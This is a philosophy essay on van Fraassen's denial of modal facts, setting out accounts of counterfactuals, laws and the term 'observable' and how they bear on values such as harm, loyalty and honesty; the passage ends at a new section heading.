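# Values and safety criteria about what would have happened, if there are no modal facts

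## Van Fraassen's denial of modal facts, and what remains of "would"

In philosophy, modality means what is necessary, what is possible or what would be the case, rather than what is actually the case. Many ordinary values are modal in this sense. A doctor's mistake harms a patient if the patient would otherwise have lived. A friend is loyal if she would stand by you in trouble, even if trouble never comes. A machine is safe, on one common criterion, if it would stop when told to. Each of these values seems to need a fact about something that did not happen, or has not happened yet.

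The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen denies that there are modal facts. He holds that nature contains no objective necessity, possibility or law, and that people who talk about what would have happened are describing the models they use to represent the world. The view has a long history among empiricists, who look to experience for knowledge of the world and find no necessity in it. Philosophers have mostly debated what the view implies for science. But someone who accepts it still has to explain what the dead patient's family are complaining about, so it also matters for ethics and for any safety criterion that uses the word "would".

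### Counterfactuals, dispositions and laws

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A had been so, B would have been so". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example that if colonial powers hadn't invaded, the Americas would be very different. Using "would" can change whether a conditional is true. Suppose that Oswald shot Kennedy and acted alone. Then "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because Kennedy is dead and somebody shot him. But "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, because nobody else was waiting to shoot him. A is usually false, as the name "counterfactual" suggests, but not always. A detective can say "if he had used arsenic, we would find exactly these traces" as part of an argument that he did use it.

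A disposition is a property that we describe by saying what a thing would do in certain conditions. A fragile glass would break if somebody dropped it, and it is fragile even while it sits in the cupboard. Loyalty seems to work the same way.

Laws of nature matter here because they seem to support such claims. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, borrows two examples from Hans Reichenbach and Carl Hempel. No solid sphere of enriched uranium is a mile across, and no solid sphere of gold is a mile across. Presumably both statements are true of the whole universe at all times. The uranium statement looks like a matter of law, since that much uranium is far beyond critical mass and would explode long before anyone finished building the sphere. The gold statement looks like an accident, since there isn't enough gold. So most people will agree that if someone had tried to build the uranium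 sphere, she would have failed, but they won't say this of a goldsmith with unlimited supplies. The two statements have the same grammar and generality, so something else must separate them, and those who believe in laws think it is something in nature.

### Constructive empiricism, and a further claim

Van Fraassen is best known for constructive empiricism, the view of science he set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes his definition, on which science aims "to give us theories which are empirically adequate" and the only belief involved in accepting a theory is that it is empirically adequate. Roughly, a theory is empirically adequate when its claims about observable things and events are all true. In his more careful version, a theory is a family of models, and it is empirically adequate if the actual observable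 phenomena fit inside at least one of them.

The rival view, scientific realism, is that science aims at a literally true story about everything, including electrons. Realists and van Fraassen interpret Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge differently. Realists think Millikan discovered something about a particle too small to see. Van Fraassen thinks he filled in a number that atomic theory had left open, and in doing so found a regularity in the observable part of the world.

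Constructive empiricism is a view about what counts as success in science, not a rule about what to believe. A constructive empiricist can believe in electrons, as long as she grants that doing science doesn't require that belief. "Observable" also covers things no one has observed, which is why James Ladyman objected that using the term covertly reintroduces counterfactuals.

Van Fraassen's rejection of modal facts is a separate claim, usually called modal nominalism. *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism* (Monton and van Fraassen 2003) quotes his slogan for it from the 1989 book: "causal and modal discourse describes features of our models, not features of the world". In an example from Berenstain and Ladyman's *Ontic Structural Realism and Modality*, physicists say not only that no material body has ever travelled faster than light, but that none *can*. If that "can" has a truth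 value independent of our current theories and models, there are objective modal facts. For van Fraassen, "impossible" here means "fits no model of the theory we accept". A process is possible if it appears in some model of the theory and necessary if it appears in all of them, and a physicist can talk this way without supposing that the range of models matches a range of possibilities in nature.

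Opponents of modal nominalism are modal realists in Monton and van Fraassen's broad sense, which covers anyone who accepts objective modal facts. David Lewis, who thought that other possible worlds exist just as ours does, held the most extreme version of this view.

Van Fraassen holds both constructive empiricism and modal nominalism, but one does not follow from the other, as Monton and van Fraassen say explicitly. A person could accept objective modal facts and still think that science aims only at getting the observable right. She would believe what the best theories imply about merely possible flying horses, which are observable, and stay agnostic about merely possible particles. In *The Scientific Image* van Fraassen did count modal nominalism as part of empiricism. Later, most fully in *The Empirical Stance* (2002), he argued that empiricism is a stance, roughly a set of attitudes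 that includes a distaste for explanation by metaphysics, and that no particular doctrine can capture it. On that view, modal nominalism can't be derived from empiricism, so its support has to come from the arguments against laws and from van Fraassen's own account of what "would" means.

### The case against laws

Charles Sanders Peirce gave an argument for believing in laws. He told a lecture audience that he was about to let go of a stone and that everyone in the room knew it would fall. If they knew this, he argued, their knowledge must correspond to something real, some active general principle. If stones had so far fallen only by chance, nobody would have any reason to expect the next one to fall.

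Van Fraassen finds an equivocation in this, because "by chance" can mean either "for no further reason" or "no more likely than the opposite". Someone who says that all bodies keep their velocity unless something acts on them, and that this is just the way things are, denies that there is a further reason without saying that the next body is as likely to stop as to carry on. Peirce would ask what entitles her to expect anything, given that one fall has no inner connection with the next. Van Fraassen replies that this is the point at issue, and asks why everything true and important about the world should have to follow from some inner connection.

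This removes one motive for believing in laws. Van Fraassen also argues that no philosophical account of what laws are can succeed, because every account faces two problems, and an easy solution to either one makes the other harder to solve.

Van Fraassen raises two problems for accounts of laws, which he calls the problem of inference and the problem of identification. The problem of inference is to explain why "it is a law that A" implies A, which is hard on some accounts even though the implication sounds trivial. The problem of identification is to say what sort of fact about the world makes something a law. Suppose a philosopher proposes that a law is a kind of necessary truth. The inference then looks safe, because whatever is necessary is actual. But she still has to say what kind of necessity she means and what in the world makes the law necessary. If she names some fact, she has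 to show that this fact implies A. If she declines to name one and calls the necessity basic, she has only labelled certain propositions "necessary", and the label doesn't make them true. Van Fraassen compares this with the constellation called Berenice's Hair, which doesn't grow on anyone's head, whatever the logic of "hair" implies.

For David Armstrong, a law is a relation of necessitation between universals, the properties of being F and being G. This at least identifies something as the law, but it leaves the problem of inference, which is to explain why a relation between two properties should force each particular F to be G. Van Fraassen thinks nobody can solve it. Armstrong (1988), in *Reply to van Fraassen*, had tried to give the relation some content by tying it to our direct experience of causation, in pressure on the body or in the working of the will. This is somewhat plausible,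 since people do seem to feel themselves pushed, but feeling one push acquaints us with only one event, and a law also has to cover pushes that nobody felt.

Lewis's theory of laws is much less metaphysical, and harder to attack. It says that the laws are the regularities common to every true theory that best balances simplicity and information. The problem of inference vanishes, because a law is true by definition. Lewis also says what fact makes something a law, namely its place in the best summaries of what happens. Van Fraassen objects that a theory's simplicity varies with the language in which it is written. Lewis has to restrict the language to words for "natural" classes, and a nominalist will not accept that there are such classes. But the objection that has lasted is a thought experiment.

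Imagine a world that obeys Newton's mechanics and his law of gravitation. It contains golden spheres in stable orbits around one another, with much smaller iron cubes lying on their surfaces, and nothing else. "All and only spheres are gold" is true there, short and very informative, so it will appear in all the best theories of that world. By Lewis's definition it is a law, and it is then physically necessary that golden things are round. Van Fraassen's intuition is that this is wrong, because there could have been a little gold cube among the iron ones, or two of the spheres could have collided and dented each other. He concludes that being true and simple is not enough to make a statement necessary.

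Although van Fraassen denies modal facts, he can fairly argue from what "could have been", because he is testing Lewis's account against the intuitions of people who believe in laws. He also says at the outset that he wants no argument of his to rest on a prior dislike of metaphysics. But because the test relies on believers' intuitions, the thought experiment can show only that Lewis's laws are not what believers wanted, and a Lewisian who doesn't mind disappointing them can keep those laws.

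### Two ways of keeping laws

A realist can also use the golden spheres to argue for the opposite conclusion. *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations* (1989) repairs the example and uses it against Lewis. According to the essay, it begs the question to deny that the roundness of gold is a law on the grounds that gold could have been cubic in that world, since anyone who thought it was a law would reject that possibility. A better reason is that Newton's laws and the starting positions already account for everything in that world, so no further law about gold is needed. But this reason relies on a difference between laws and starting conditions, which the essay proposes to take as basic. On this view, lawhood is primitive, and nothing else makes a regularity a law.

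This approach makes sense of much modal talk. The most important laws, such as Newton's second law and Schrödinger's equation, describe how the state of a system changes over time. Such a law has a definite class of models, and these can serve as the physically possible worlds. The bowling ball "had to" fall when someone removed its support, because it falls in every model that contains an unsupported bowling ball.

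Van Fraassen's dilemma is aimed at views that take laws as primitive. Such a view declines to identify what a law is, so he will say that its inference from law to fact rests on a label. The essay replies that every theory has primitives and that we should judge them by how much they organise. That reply is respectable, and the dilemma does not refute it, but it has a drawback, which the essay states openly. Suppose a coin comes up heads on every flip ever made. A law that heads must come up would produce that history, but so would a law that gives heads an even chance, with enough luck. The two worlds would look exactly alike and differ in their laws, and an empiricist will ask why we should posit that difference.

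Some philosophers who accept laws of nature also tie them to what can be measured. In *Contact with the Nomic*, Earman and Roberts (2005) defend Humean supervenience (named after David Hume), the view that two worlds cannot differ in their laws unless they differ somewhere in the plain facts that a finite and reliable measurement could detect. Their argument starts from a pair of theories, such as two versions of electromagnetism. In one version, all four of Maxwell's equations are laws. In the other, only the two with "curl" terms are laws. The remaining two happen to hold at one moment, and the curl equations then guarantee that they hold at every other moment. If laws could differ without any detectable difference, no evidence could ever favour either version, and nobody could have empirical grounds for calling anything a law. Earman and Roberts want to keep calling things laws on empirical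 grounds, so they conclude that laws cannot differ in this way.

They are not answering van Fraassen, and they explicitly set aside anyone who denies that science discovers laws. In one respect they are his allies, since they liken their argument to his complaint about believers who run risks that no experience could expose. But he would probably object to their starting point too, because they define the detectable facts in terms of *nomically* reliable procedures, whose reliability already involves laws. They offer a middle position. As Berenstain and Ladyman point out, someone who rejects necessity in nature can still accept objective modal facts if she reduces them to patterns in what actually happens. The golden spheres are the standing problem for the best-known version of that reduction.

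None of this shows that belief in laws is a mistake. Every account of laws leaves a gap that its author cannot close, puts necessities in the wrong places, or posits differences that nobody could detect. It is reasonable to do without laws to avoid these problems, but also to accept the problems if you think science is unintelligible without laws. Berenstain and Ladyman think the burden of proof lies on the sceptic, because modal notions are used throughout science. One of their examples is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have equal numbers of males and females. Whenever one sex becomes scarce, parents who produce more of it have more grandchildren, so the population would have ended up at one to one *whatever* ratio it had started from. Without the "would", little of the explanation is left. Van Fraassen accepts that he has to say something about such "would" sentences.

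### What "would" means without modal facts

His account starts from the speaker. Somebody who asserts a counterfactual always holds certain things fixed. Some of them are particular facts about the case, and others are general opinions, mostly unspoken, about how such things go. Call all of this K. Then:

"If A had been so, B would have been so" is true, relative to a context, when A together with K logically entails B.

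The standard example in Monton and van Fraassen is "If you had looked in that drawer, you would have seen the letter." Asked why, the speaker says, "Because the letter is in that drawer." Her K contains the letter's location and some commonly known generalisations about light and eyesight. Together with the supposition that you looked, these imply that you saw the letter. She needs no alternative world in which you look in the drawer, and no extra fact about the look you didn't take.

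In the other, less comfortable example, a woman with a bomb is asked, "Would this bomb have exploded if you had pulled the pin?" The questioner holds fixed that the bomb was live, which makes the answer yes. But she answers, "No, because I would not have pulled the pin without first disarming the bomb." She holds her own caution fixed and lets the state of the bomb vary. Each answer follows from its own K, and on van Fraassen's view no further fact makes one of them the real answer. Someone inspecting the explosives wants the questioner's answer, while someone judging how careful the woman is might want hers.

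Sometimes K contradicts A outright. If you ask a man whether he would forgive his brother for torturing a suspected terrorist, he may say "My brother would not do that!" and refuse to go on. He has a point, since anything follows from a contradiction. The conversation can't continue until he gives up something he is assuming.

The account also explains why adding a condition to a true counterfactual can make it false. If every F must be G, then everything that is both F and H must be G too. But "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true while "if I had struck this match when it was wet, it would have lit" is false. K includes the dryness of the match for the first sentence, but the speaker has to drop it for the second, which supposes that the match was wet.

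Van Fraassen holds that counterfactuals are true or false relative to a context, much as "it is raining here" is true or false relative to a place. People often misreport him as saying that modal talk is meaningless, or that all counterfactuals are false. He denies only that counterfactuals are true apart from any context, and even then there are exceptions such as "if A had been so, A would have been so", which is true whatever anyone holds fixed. A speaker also can't make a counterfactual true by wishing. Once she has settled what she is holding fixed, and provided she has her facts right, whether it is true is not up to her. If the letter is really in the kitchen, then her sentence about the drawer rested on a mistake. Monton and van Fraassen admit that this does not fully explain modal nominalism, and that van Fraassen never claimed to have a satisfactory theory of language to go with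 it.

The account is weakest on the general statements in K. From the fact that all silver melts at about 960°C, we infer that this silver spoon would have melted if it had got that hot. But from the fact that all the coins in Nelson Goodman's pocket were silver, we don't infer that this nickel would have been silver if it had been in his pocket. Goodman concluded that laws support counterfactuals and accidental generalisations do not. For van Fraassen, the difference is that people hold the melting point fixed when they imagine heating the spoon, but give up the generalisation about the pocket when they imagine adding a nickel. Speakers may hold a statement fixed because they believe it is a law, but they can hold any other kind of statement fixed in the same way.

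Van Fraassen must still explain why people, when they reason about what would have happened, so reliably hold fixed the melting point of silver but not the contents of Goodman's pocket. His answer has to be that the theories people accept guide how they talk, and that silver has that melting point in all the models of those theories, while Goodman's pocket is full of silver in hardly any of them. A realist will want to know why theories with a fixed melting point are the ones worth accepting. Van Fraassen thinks their success in fitting the phenomena is answer enough, and from there the two sides only repeat themselves.

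Context-dependence alone doesn't settle the matter in van Fraassen's favour, either. *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations* allows that interests and context affect which counterfactuals we accept. On its account the laws are definite, and the looseness comes from everything else that speakers bring in. The question about the bomb has two answers because two people keep different things fixed. A realist can agree with that and still insist that nobody chooses the chemistry of the explosive. The essay argues that anyone who wants counterfactuals to be objectively true must accept laws as part of the world. Both sides could accept this conditional, since van Fraassen doesn't want objectively true counterfactuals and so isn't committed to laws by it.

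Most philosophers learn a different account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the 1960s and 1970s. On their account, "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds where A holds that are most similar to ours. In the most similar worlds where you look in the drawer, the letter is still there and your eyes still work, so you see it. The bomb example has two answers on this account as well, because one can judge similarity by whether the bomb is still live or by whether its owner is still careful. Van Fraassen credits this analysis with solving the puzzle of the wet match, and he drew much of his case for context-dependence from it. But he disagrees with Lewis, who took the other worlds to be as real as ours. Van Fraassen suggests that someone who doesn't believe in them can read "world" as "model" and keep the logic.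 The two accounts will then agree about most sentences, but only Lewis's includes anything beyond the actual world for a true counterfactual to be about.

### What someone values when she values a "would"

This may be enough for science, since a physicist can carry on with her work after learning that her "cannot" describes her models. It is less clear that it is enough for the patient's family. Suppose a clamp slips during an operation, the patient dies, and an expert testifies that he would have lived if the clamp had held. On van Fraassen's account, her testimony may well be true, because survival follows from the clamp's holding, together with accepted medicine and the facts about the patient that she kept fixed. But the family did not think they were grieving over a relation between premises and a conclusion. And if another expert, equally entitled to her choices, keeps different facts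 fixed and gets a different answer, it is unclear whether the slip harmed him.

Suppose someone values B's being what would have happened. Anyone who denies modal facts has four possible accounts of what that person values. A fifth option is to stop denying modal facts.

- On the model-relative reading, she values B's following from A together with an accepted model and the facts that she holds fixed.
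- On the occurrent-property reading, she values an actual, non-modal property that the modal word picks out, as "fragile" might pick out something in the structure of the glass.
- On the actual-trials reading, she values what happens in real cases where A comes true.
- She can drop the value, and hold with the ethical actualist that only what actually happens bears on how good an outcome is.
- She can accept modal facts, and say that what would have happened is exactly what she values.

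## The word "observable": a counterfactual inside van Fraassen's own view

Van Fraassen has a modal criterion of his own to defend. On his view, someone who accepts a scientific theory need believe only its claims about observable things, and "observable" seems to mean that we would see the thing if it were in front of us, which is a counterfactual. If counterfactuals are true only relative to what a speaker holds fixed, then the line between the claims a scientist commits herself to and those she can leave open seems to depend on the speaker too. Van Fraassen can't accept that, but he can't do without the word "observable" either. The solution he and Bradley Monton propose is the clearest example of the occurrent-property reading.

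It would be simpler to talk about what people actually observe, and Marc Alspector-Kelly suggested that a modest empiricist should, since beliefs about everything observable already go far beyond experience. Monton and van Fraassen answer that a science aiming only to match actual observations would have no reason to produce phenomena nobody had seen before, which good scientists do all the time. Their reply to Ladyman weakens this answer. Ladyman had described scientists who can create conditions that have never existed and never will again, and asked why they should bother if they care only about actual phenomena. Monton and van Fraassen reply that by running the experiment the scientists make a new phenomenon actual. But the scientists also make it observed, so the same reply would defend a science that cared only about observations. A better reason for keeping "observable" is that a palaeontologist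 who gets dinosaurs wrong has failed, even though nobody ever saw a living one.

Van Fraassen's rough guide is that a thing is observable if, in some circumstances, we observe it when it is present to us. Logicians often use an "if" that makes a conditional false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Read with that "if", the guide counts far too many things as observable. Muller (2005), in *The Deep Black Sea*, gives the example of microbes near the bottom of the ocean, where no person and no ray of light has ever been. These microbes are never present to us, so "if it is present to us, we observe it" is never false of them, and they count as observable. So does nearly everything else in the universe. The guide makes sense only if it means that we would observe the thing if it were present to us.

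### Ladyman's seven steps

James Ladyman argued in *What's Really Wrong with Constructive Empiricism?* (2000) that van Fraassen cannot afford this "would". Monton and van Fraassen set out the main part of his argument in seven steps:

1. Counterfactuals have no objective truth value.
2. "X is observable" implies "if we encountered X in suitable circumstances, we would observe it".
3. "X is observable" has an objective truth value.
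4. Whatever a true statement implies is true, and whatever a statement with an objective truth value implies has one too.
5. So "if we encountered X in suitable circumstances, we would observe it" has an objective truth value.
6. This holds for any X, including things we never encounter.
7. So some counterfactuals have an objective truth value.

The last step contradicts the first. Van Fraassen can't avoid this contradiction by giving up step 3, because he needs observability to be a matter of fact. Beek (2007) explains Ladyman's reasoning in *Can Modal Agnosticism Save Constructive Empiricism?* A constructive empiricist who let observability vary with the theory would, on this reasoning, be resting her whole attitude to science on an arbitrary distinction.

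Monton and van Fraassen narrow step 1 to exclude the trivial counterfactuals that are true in every context. Their main reply is that "implies" is ambiguous in step 2. Someone might tell a smoker, "Science implies that your health is threatened by tobacco smoke." She takes facts about him for granted, including that he is human, and applies a general scientific claim to him. She doesn't mean that science itself contains those facts. Her claim follows from science together with the context, which Monton and van Fraassen call contextual implication.

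"Observable" works the same way in their example of Phobos, a moon of Mars. Phobos is observable because we would see it if we were close enough. That conditional is true when the speaker holds fixed some facts about Phobos and about human eyes. So step 2 is acceptable if "implies" means "contextually implies". But contextual implication can lead from a statement that is true in every context to one that is true only in some. Step 4 is therefore false, and step 5 doesn't follow.

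Monton and van Fraassen admit that "observable" depends on context in one respect, because it is short for "observable by us", and "us" might one day include dolphins or visitors from another planet. But they hold that once a speaker has settled who "we" are, the word stands for a plain fact. The logic is sound, but it only blocks Ladyman's argument. They still need to explain what that fact is, if it isn't a fact about what we would see.

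### The gun flashes

They first point out that a modal word needn't stand for a modal property. Several societies might have different words for fire. One society's word means "rapid oxidation", and another's means "rapid escape of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. A third society's word means "the kind of event that exists both in our world and in a world with bountiful gods". The societies all apply their words to the same fires, and nobody would conclude from the third society's word that being on fire has something to do with gods in another world.

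Monton and van Fraassen's main example is a real case. A neighbour of van Fraassen's, a physiologist funded by the Canadian armed forces, was trying to find out which gun flashes are visible at night from within effective rifle range. The obvious things to measure were a flash's duration and intensity. If the work succeeded, he would report ranges of values that were together necessary and sufficient for visibility, plotted against conditions such as humidity and ambient light. These are all actual properties of the flash or the night air. Monton and van Fraassen remark that nobody would have been very enthusiastic about a report that mentioned other possible worlds. But a flash can be visible when nobody is looking, so the neighbour was doing more than counting the flashes that people saw.

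They treat the moons of Jupiter similarly. "If the moons were present to us, we would observe them" follows from facts about how the moons are made and how we are made. Van Fraassen wrote in 1980 that a human being is, for physics, a kind of measuring apparatus with certain limits, and that the "able" in "observable" refers to those limits. Scientists have to rely on their current theories to find the limits, but on his view the limits themselves don't depend on anyone's theory.

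Suppose someone sorts things by whether they would do B in conditions A, and the things in one class turn out to share an actual property P, which she can describe without mentioning what anything would do. On the occurrent-property reading, the modal word for that class, such as "visible" or "fragile", refers to P, and if she values things for being in the class, then P is what she values. She can still use "would" to find members of the class, but being visible or fragile is just having P.

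We can only learn what P is empirically, and it varies with the conditions and the observer. A flash too faint for a man to see at rifle range may be bright enough for an owl. It is also odd to say that anyone values P for its own sake. A soldier wants a rifle with a faint flash because intense flashes give soldiers away, and he doesn't want to get shot. The reading handles his case well because he fears an actual event and P is a good sign of it.

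### The flash that nobody was there to see

Suppose a rifle goes off in an empty desert and its flash falls inside the physiologist's range. Calling this flash visible might mean only that it has P, but then "flashes with P are visible" is true by definition. It might mean that people see such flashes whenever they are looking, but nobody is looking in the desert. Or it might mean that anyone there would have seen it, which is again a counterfactual.

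Ladyman pressed this point in a 2004 reply. As Beek reports it, he argued that generalisations about what actually happens can't settle what would happen if unobserved things were present to someone, unless those generalisations reflect something objective, as laws are supposed to do. Ladyman concluded that van Fraassen, who doesn't believe in laws, could never use science to distinguish what is objectively unobservable from what nobody has observed yet.

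Van Fraassen can answer by choosing the first meaning. Constructive empiricism needs a line between the observable and the unobservable that doesn't vary with the speaker, and P supplies one. The experiments give him a reason to draw the line there, since people who look for flashes see the ones with P and miss the others. He still has to generalise from the tested flashes to the rest, but so does a believer in laws. However, he can't offer P as a substitute to somebody who cares about what would have happened in the desert, and can only tell her that there was no such fact.

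Ladyman's second argument was that we are sure there are no dragons because we would have seen them if there were, so even if observability is a non-modal property, nobody can separate it from the counterfactual. Van Fraassen himself had written that flying horses are observable, and "that is why we are so sure that there aren't any". But he can reach this conclusion without a counterfactual. When something large and opaque stands in daylight in front of people who are looking, they see it. People have looked in a great many places and have seen no dragons, so there are no dragons in those places. The generalisation applies to dragons, but we have plenty of evidence for it from animals that exist, such as cows.

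Muller wants van Fraassen to succeed but thinks that his appeal to context cannot work as it stands. He complains that "context" is too vague to support an argument and that philosophers resort to the word whenever they are in trouble. He also takes an objection from Stathis Psillos. If flying to Jupiter in a saucer counts as a suitable context for observing its moons, then shrinking, boarding a tiny submarine and sailing through a patient's bloodstream should count as one for observing blood cells. Blood cells would then be observable, and with enough imagination so would everything else. Allowing only contexts that leave people's powers of observation unchanged would be circular, because to apply that rule we must already know which changes affect what people can observe, which is what the rule was supposed to help us find out.

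Muller's solution is to get rid of the conditional. We call a door frame passable if people can walk through it. A builder can just say that it must be at least about a metre wide and two metres high. Someone chose those numbers with people in mind, but the rule itself mentions neither people nor walking. Muller does the same for "observable", using measurements of human vision. In his criterion, an object is observable if there is some distance d of at least ten centimetres, and some wavelength λ between 400 and 800 nanometres, for which

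s(λ) < E(T, λ, S, d).

Here s(λ) is the least energy per second at wavelength λ to which the eye responds. E is the energy per second that an object with surface S and temperature T sends to an eye at distance d, in both emitted and reflected light. Muller also requires some temperature and pressure at which both the object and a human being survive, and without one the question has no answer.

He admits the criterion is rather useless in practice, because for most objects nobody has the data. So he offers a definition that he takes to cover the same objects. X is observable if, for each of us, the wave theory of light has a model in which that person is in front of X and sees it. A deep-sea fish is observable because in one of the models it is in an aquarium. Pegasus is observable too, although he doesn't exist. The shrunken submariner makes no difference, because the only observers in the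 models are actual people at their actual size.

This is a real improvement, but it changes the kind of answer van Fraassen has. The definition mentions models of an accepted theory, so it belongs to the model-relative reading. The criterion depends on more than occurrent properties, although it looks like a list of them. A fish in total darkness reflects no light, so the criterion has to use the light it *would* reflect if someone switched on a lamp. To avoid the "would", Muller has to calculate that light from the fish's molecules using quantum theory. We therefore need an accepted theory to determine which untested things have P, and the occurrent-property reading depends on the model-relative one.

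Muller doesn't mind relying on theory. He asks what more reliable basis there could be, and he rejects the assumption that a claim stops being objective when it depends on a context. He counts a claim as objective if people can check it publicly without relying on anything subjective. By that standard, "the flash would have been visible" is as objective as the physics behind it.

This creates a difficulty for van Fraassen. Alan Musgrave objected that a constructive empiricist can't even believe that electrons are unobservable, because that is a claim about electrons and she suspends belief about those. Observation won't help her because, as Muller argued in 2004, an experimenter sees nothing whether a supposed object is real and unobservable, unreal but observable, or neither real nor observable. Only a theory can distinguish these cases. Muller therefore amends van Fraassen's policy so that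 the constructive empiricist also believes what the theory of light implies about which things are observable. Realists will ask why she should believe that much about electrons and no more.

### Withholding belief about other worlds

Another way to keep counterfactuals is to accept Lewis's account of what they mean without accepting his worlds. John Divers calls this modal agnosticism. For Lewis, there could have been blue swans if some possible world contains blue swans. The agnostic doesn't know whether there are any worlds besides the actual one, so she won't say that there could have been blue swans. But "If A had been so, B would have been so" is true when there is *no* relevantly similar world in which A is so and B isn't. Saying that there are no such worlds doesn't commit her to there being any others, so she can assert the counterfactual. Beek thinks this is all a constructive empiricist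 needs in order to say that we would see the moons of Jupiter.

So the agnostic can still assert "would" and "must" claims, but not most "could" claims. The exceptions are those where an actual person can stand in for the missing possibility. In Beek's example, she can assert that David Attenborough could have worked for Channel 4 because someone sufficiently like him actually works there.

A negative claim about other worlds is too easy to satisfy. If there are no other worlds, then no world contains a rifle shot that nobody actually fired, so it is true both that the enemy would have seen the flash and that he wouldn't have. The agnostic doesn't know whether there are other worlds, so she can't rule this out. She can assert that the enemy would have missed the flash, but she can never *deny* that he would have seen it, because her denial would imply that there is another world in which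 he misses it. A soldier who wants a rifle whose flash would go unseen wants it to be false that the enemy would see the flash, and the agnostic can't promise him that. The constructive empiricist has the same problem when she calls something unobservable, unless people have actually been in front of such a thing and failed to see it.

It is also unclear whether the agnostic has gained anything over van Fraassen. She needs a reason to think that no relevant world has A without B. If her reason is that the relevant worlds match certain facts and generalisations, which together with A entail B, then the entailment is enough and she doesn't need to appeal to worlds.

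### Modal claims as licences to infer

Monton and van Fraassen compare van Fraassen's view with that of Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars thought that people who accept a theory commit themselves to drawing the inferences it allows from any premises, and that they signal this commitment with words like "must" and "would". On this view, somebody who calls the desert flash visible is telling her listeners that if they suppose somebody was there, they may infer that he saw it. She is not describing an extra fact about the desert.

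Later philosophers have developed this idea further. Simon Blackburn, who takes moral judgements to express attitudes, has suggested that a similar account could work for modal judgements. Amie Thomasson's normativism holds that claims about what is metaphysically necessary convey rules for using words, so "bachelors must be unmarried" conveys a rule for using "bachelor". Neither view requires a realm of possibilities for modal sentences to describe.

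The most useful version for thinking about values is Ismael's, in *An Empiricist's Guide to Objective Modality*. She asks what creatures like us use modal beliefs for. Someone deciding what to do has to work out what would happen if she did each of several things, only one of which she will do. Beliefs about what actually happens aren't enough for this. Ismael imagines a coin that lands heads on exactly half of all its tosses, but with every heads falling before the birth of Socrates or after the year 3011. Despite that overall frequency, it would be foolish to take even odds on heads today. Similarly, you might try to bring about an exception to a mere regularity, but trying to do so for a law would be a waste of time.

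For this reason Ismael treats claims about laws and chances as projections from actual patterns that people can use to predict and choose, not just as summaries of what happens. She also denies that they describe anything beyond what happens, and asks why anyone in this world would act on them if they were about other worlds. She does not explain why the world is so well suited to projection, which she says is a different topic, so believers in laws will think that she has left out the main thing.

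On this view, it makes sense to use "would" claims in pursuit of something else. The soldier wants to come home, and "they would see that flash" helps him choose his rifle. Ismael notes that people also need such claims about the past to assign responsibility and learn practical lessons. A hospital that accepts "he would have lived if the clamp had held" will buy better clamps. But a licence to infer is a strange thing to care about in itself. If someone insists that she cares about what would have happened, and not about any lesson or future patient, an inference-licence view can explain why people talk as she does, but it gives her nothing to value.

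### Possibilities within reach of experiment

In *Structural Realism or Modal Empiricism?* (2018), Quentin Ruyant defends modal empiricism, the view that there really are possibilities in nature and that people learn about them by experiment. He takes a possible situation to be a way some actual situation could be if a few things about it were different and everything else stayed the same. It is not a complete alternative world.

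Physicists already seem to reason like this. They vary the height, speed or temperature in their experiments and draw conclusions about every value, including values that nobody will ever try. Someone who has watched many things fall near the ground concludes that anything she dropped there would accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared. If she later finds that things accelerate less at high altitude, she restricts the claim to the conditions in which she tested it. Ruyant calls this ordinary induction, over possible situations as well as actual ones.

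The claims that survive such corrections hold only relative to a background, and Ruyant gives a logical reason. Write □ for "it is a matter of natural necessity that". Let A be the arrival of a ray of light at a mirror, B its reflection at the same angle, and C the absence of a magnetic field. Suppose that a new theory implies

□(C → (A → B)).

It does not follow that

C → □(A → B).

The old law of reflection isn't necessary even where it works, because there could have been a magnetic field there. It is necessary only if we hold C fixed. Ruyant uses this against structural realists such as Ladyman, who think that science reveals the modal structure of the world. On Ruyant's own view, a true "would" statement gives us a well-founded expectation relative to a background, and often nobody can say exactly what that background is until a better theory is available.

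This is close to van Fraassen's account of counterfactuals, but Ruyant keeps objective constraints on what is possible, which makes him a modal realist in Monton and van Fraassen's broad sense. He can therefore say that the physiologist samples possible viewings when he tests his flashes, and that his conclusion covers the flash in the desert that nobody saw. On this view, someone who cares whether that flash would have been visible cares about a real feature of the situation, as long as she says what she is holding fixed.

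Ruyant's view depends on whether the situations people have observed are a representative sample of the possible ones. A pollster who doubts her sample can ask more people, but nobody can inspect a possibility that was never realised, because any situation they inspect is an actual one. Ruyant grants that his view is more adventurous than constructive empiricism, but replies that every theory of knowledge includes some metaphysics and that people seem to experience possibilities for action directly. Van Fraassen could agree about the experience and still doubt that anyone can learn from it what an unfired rifle would have done.

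## The loyal friend and the master who never interferes: values about dispositions

The soldier choosing a rifle wants a faint flash only as a means to survival, so he loses nothing if "visible" stands for a range of intensities. Loyalty is harder to treat this way. Most people value loyalty for its own sake, even in friends who have never had to show it. A woman would be hurt to learn that an old friend would have dropped her if she had lost her money, even if her money was safe.

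Southwood (2015), in *Democracy as a Modally Demanding Value*, calls values "modally demanding" if they depend on what would happen as well as on what does happen. Honesty is one such value, but pleasure isn't, since anyone who has the feeling has the pleasure. Southwood imagines a woman who has never deceived anyone, but only because she has never stood to gain by it. She would lie without hesitation for a small advantage, and he thinks it would be a mistake to call her honest. Similarly, if two people keep each other company on a desert island but would have no wish to meet again after a rescue, they aren't really friends, or at least not friends of the kind most people hope for.

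Each of these values has a less demanding counterpart that depends only on what people actually do. Honesty's counterpart is telling the truth, and friendship's is a mixture of concern, loyalty and companionship. On Southwood's account, someone has the demanding value only if she actually has the counterpart and would still have it in some range of other circumstances. The range is limited, so your friend needn't go on caring about you if you become a serial killer, and an honest person may lie to a murderer who is looking for his victim. Southwood thinks anyone who understands friendship knows roughly where the limits are, although they vary between kinds of friendship. Luck has the opposite structure, since a man who breaks his neck and can still walk is lucky partly because he would have fared worse in other similar accidents.

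### Pettit's robust goods

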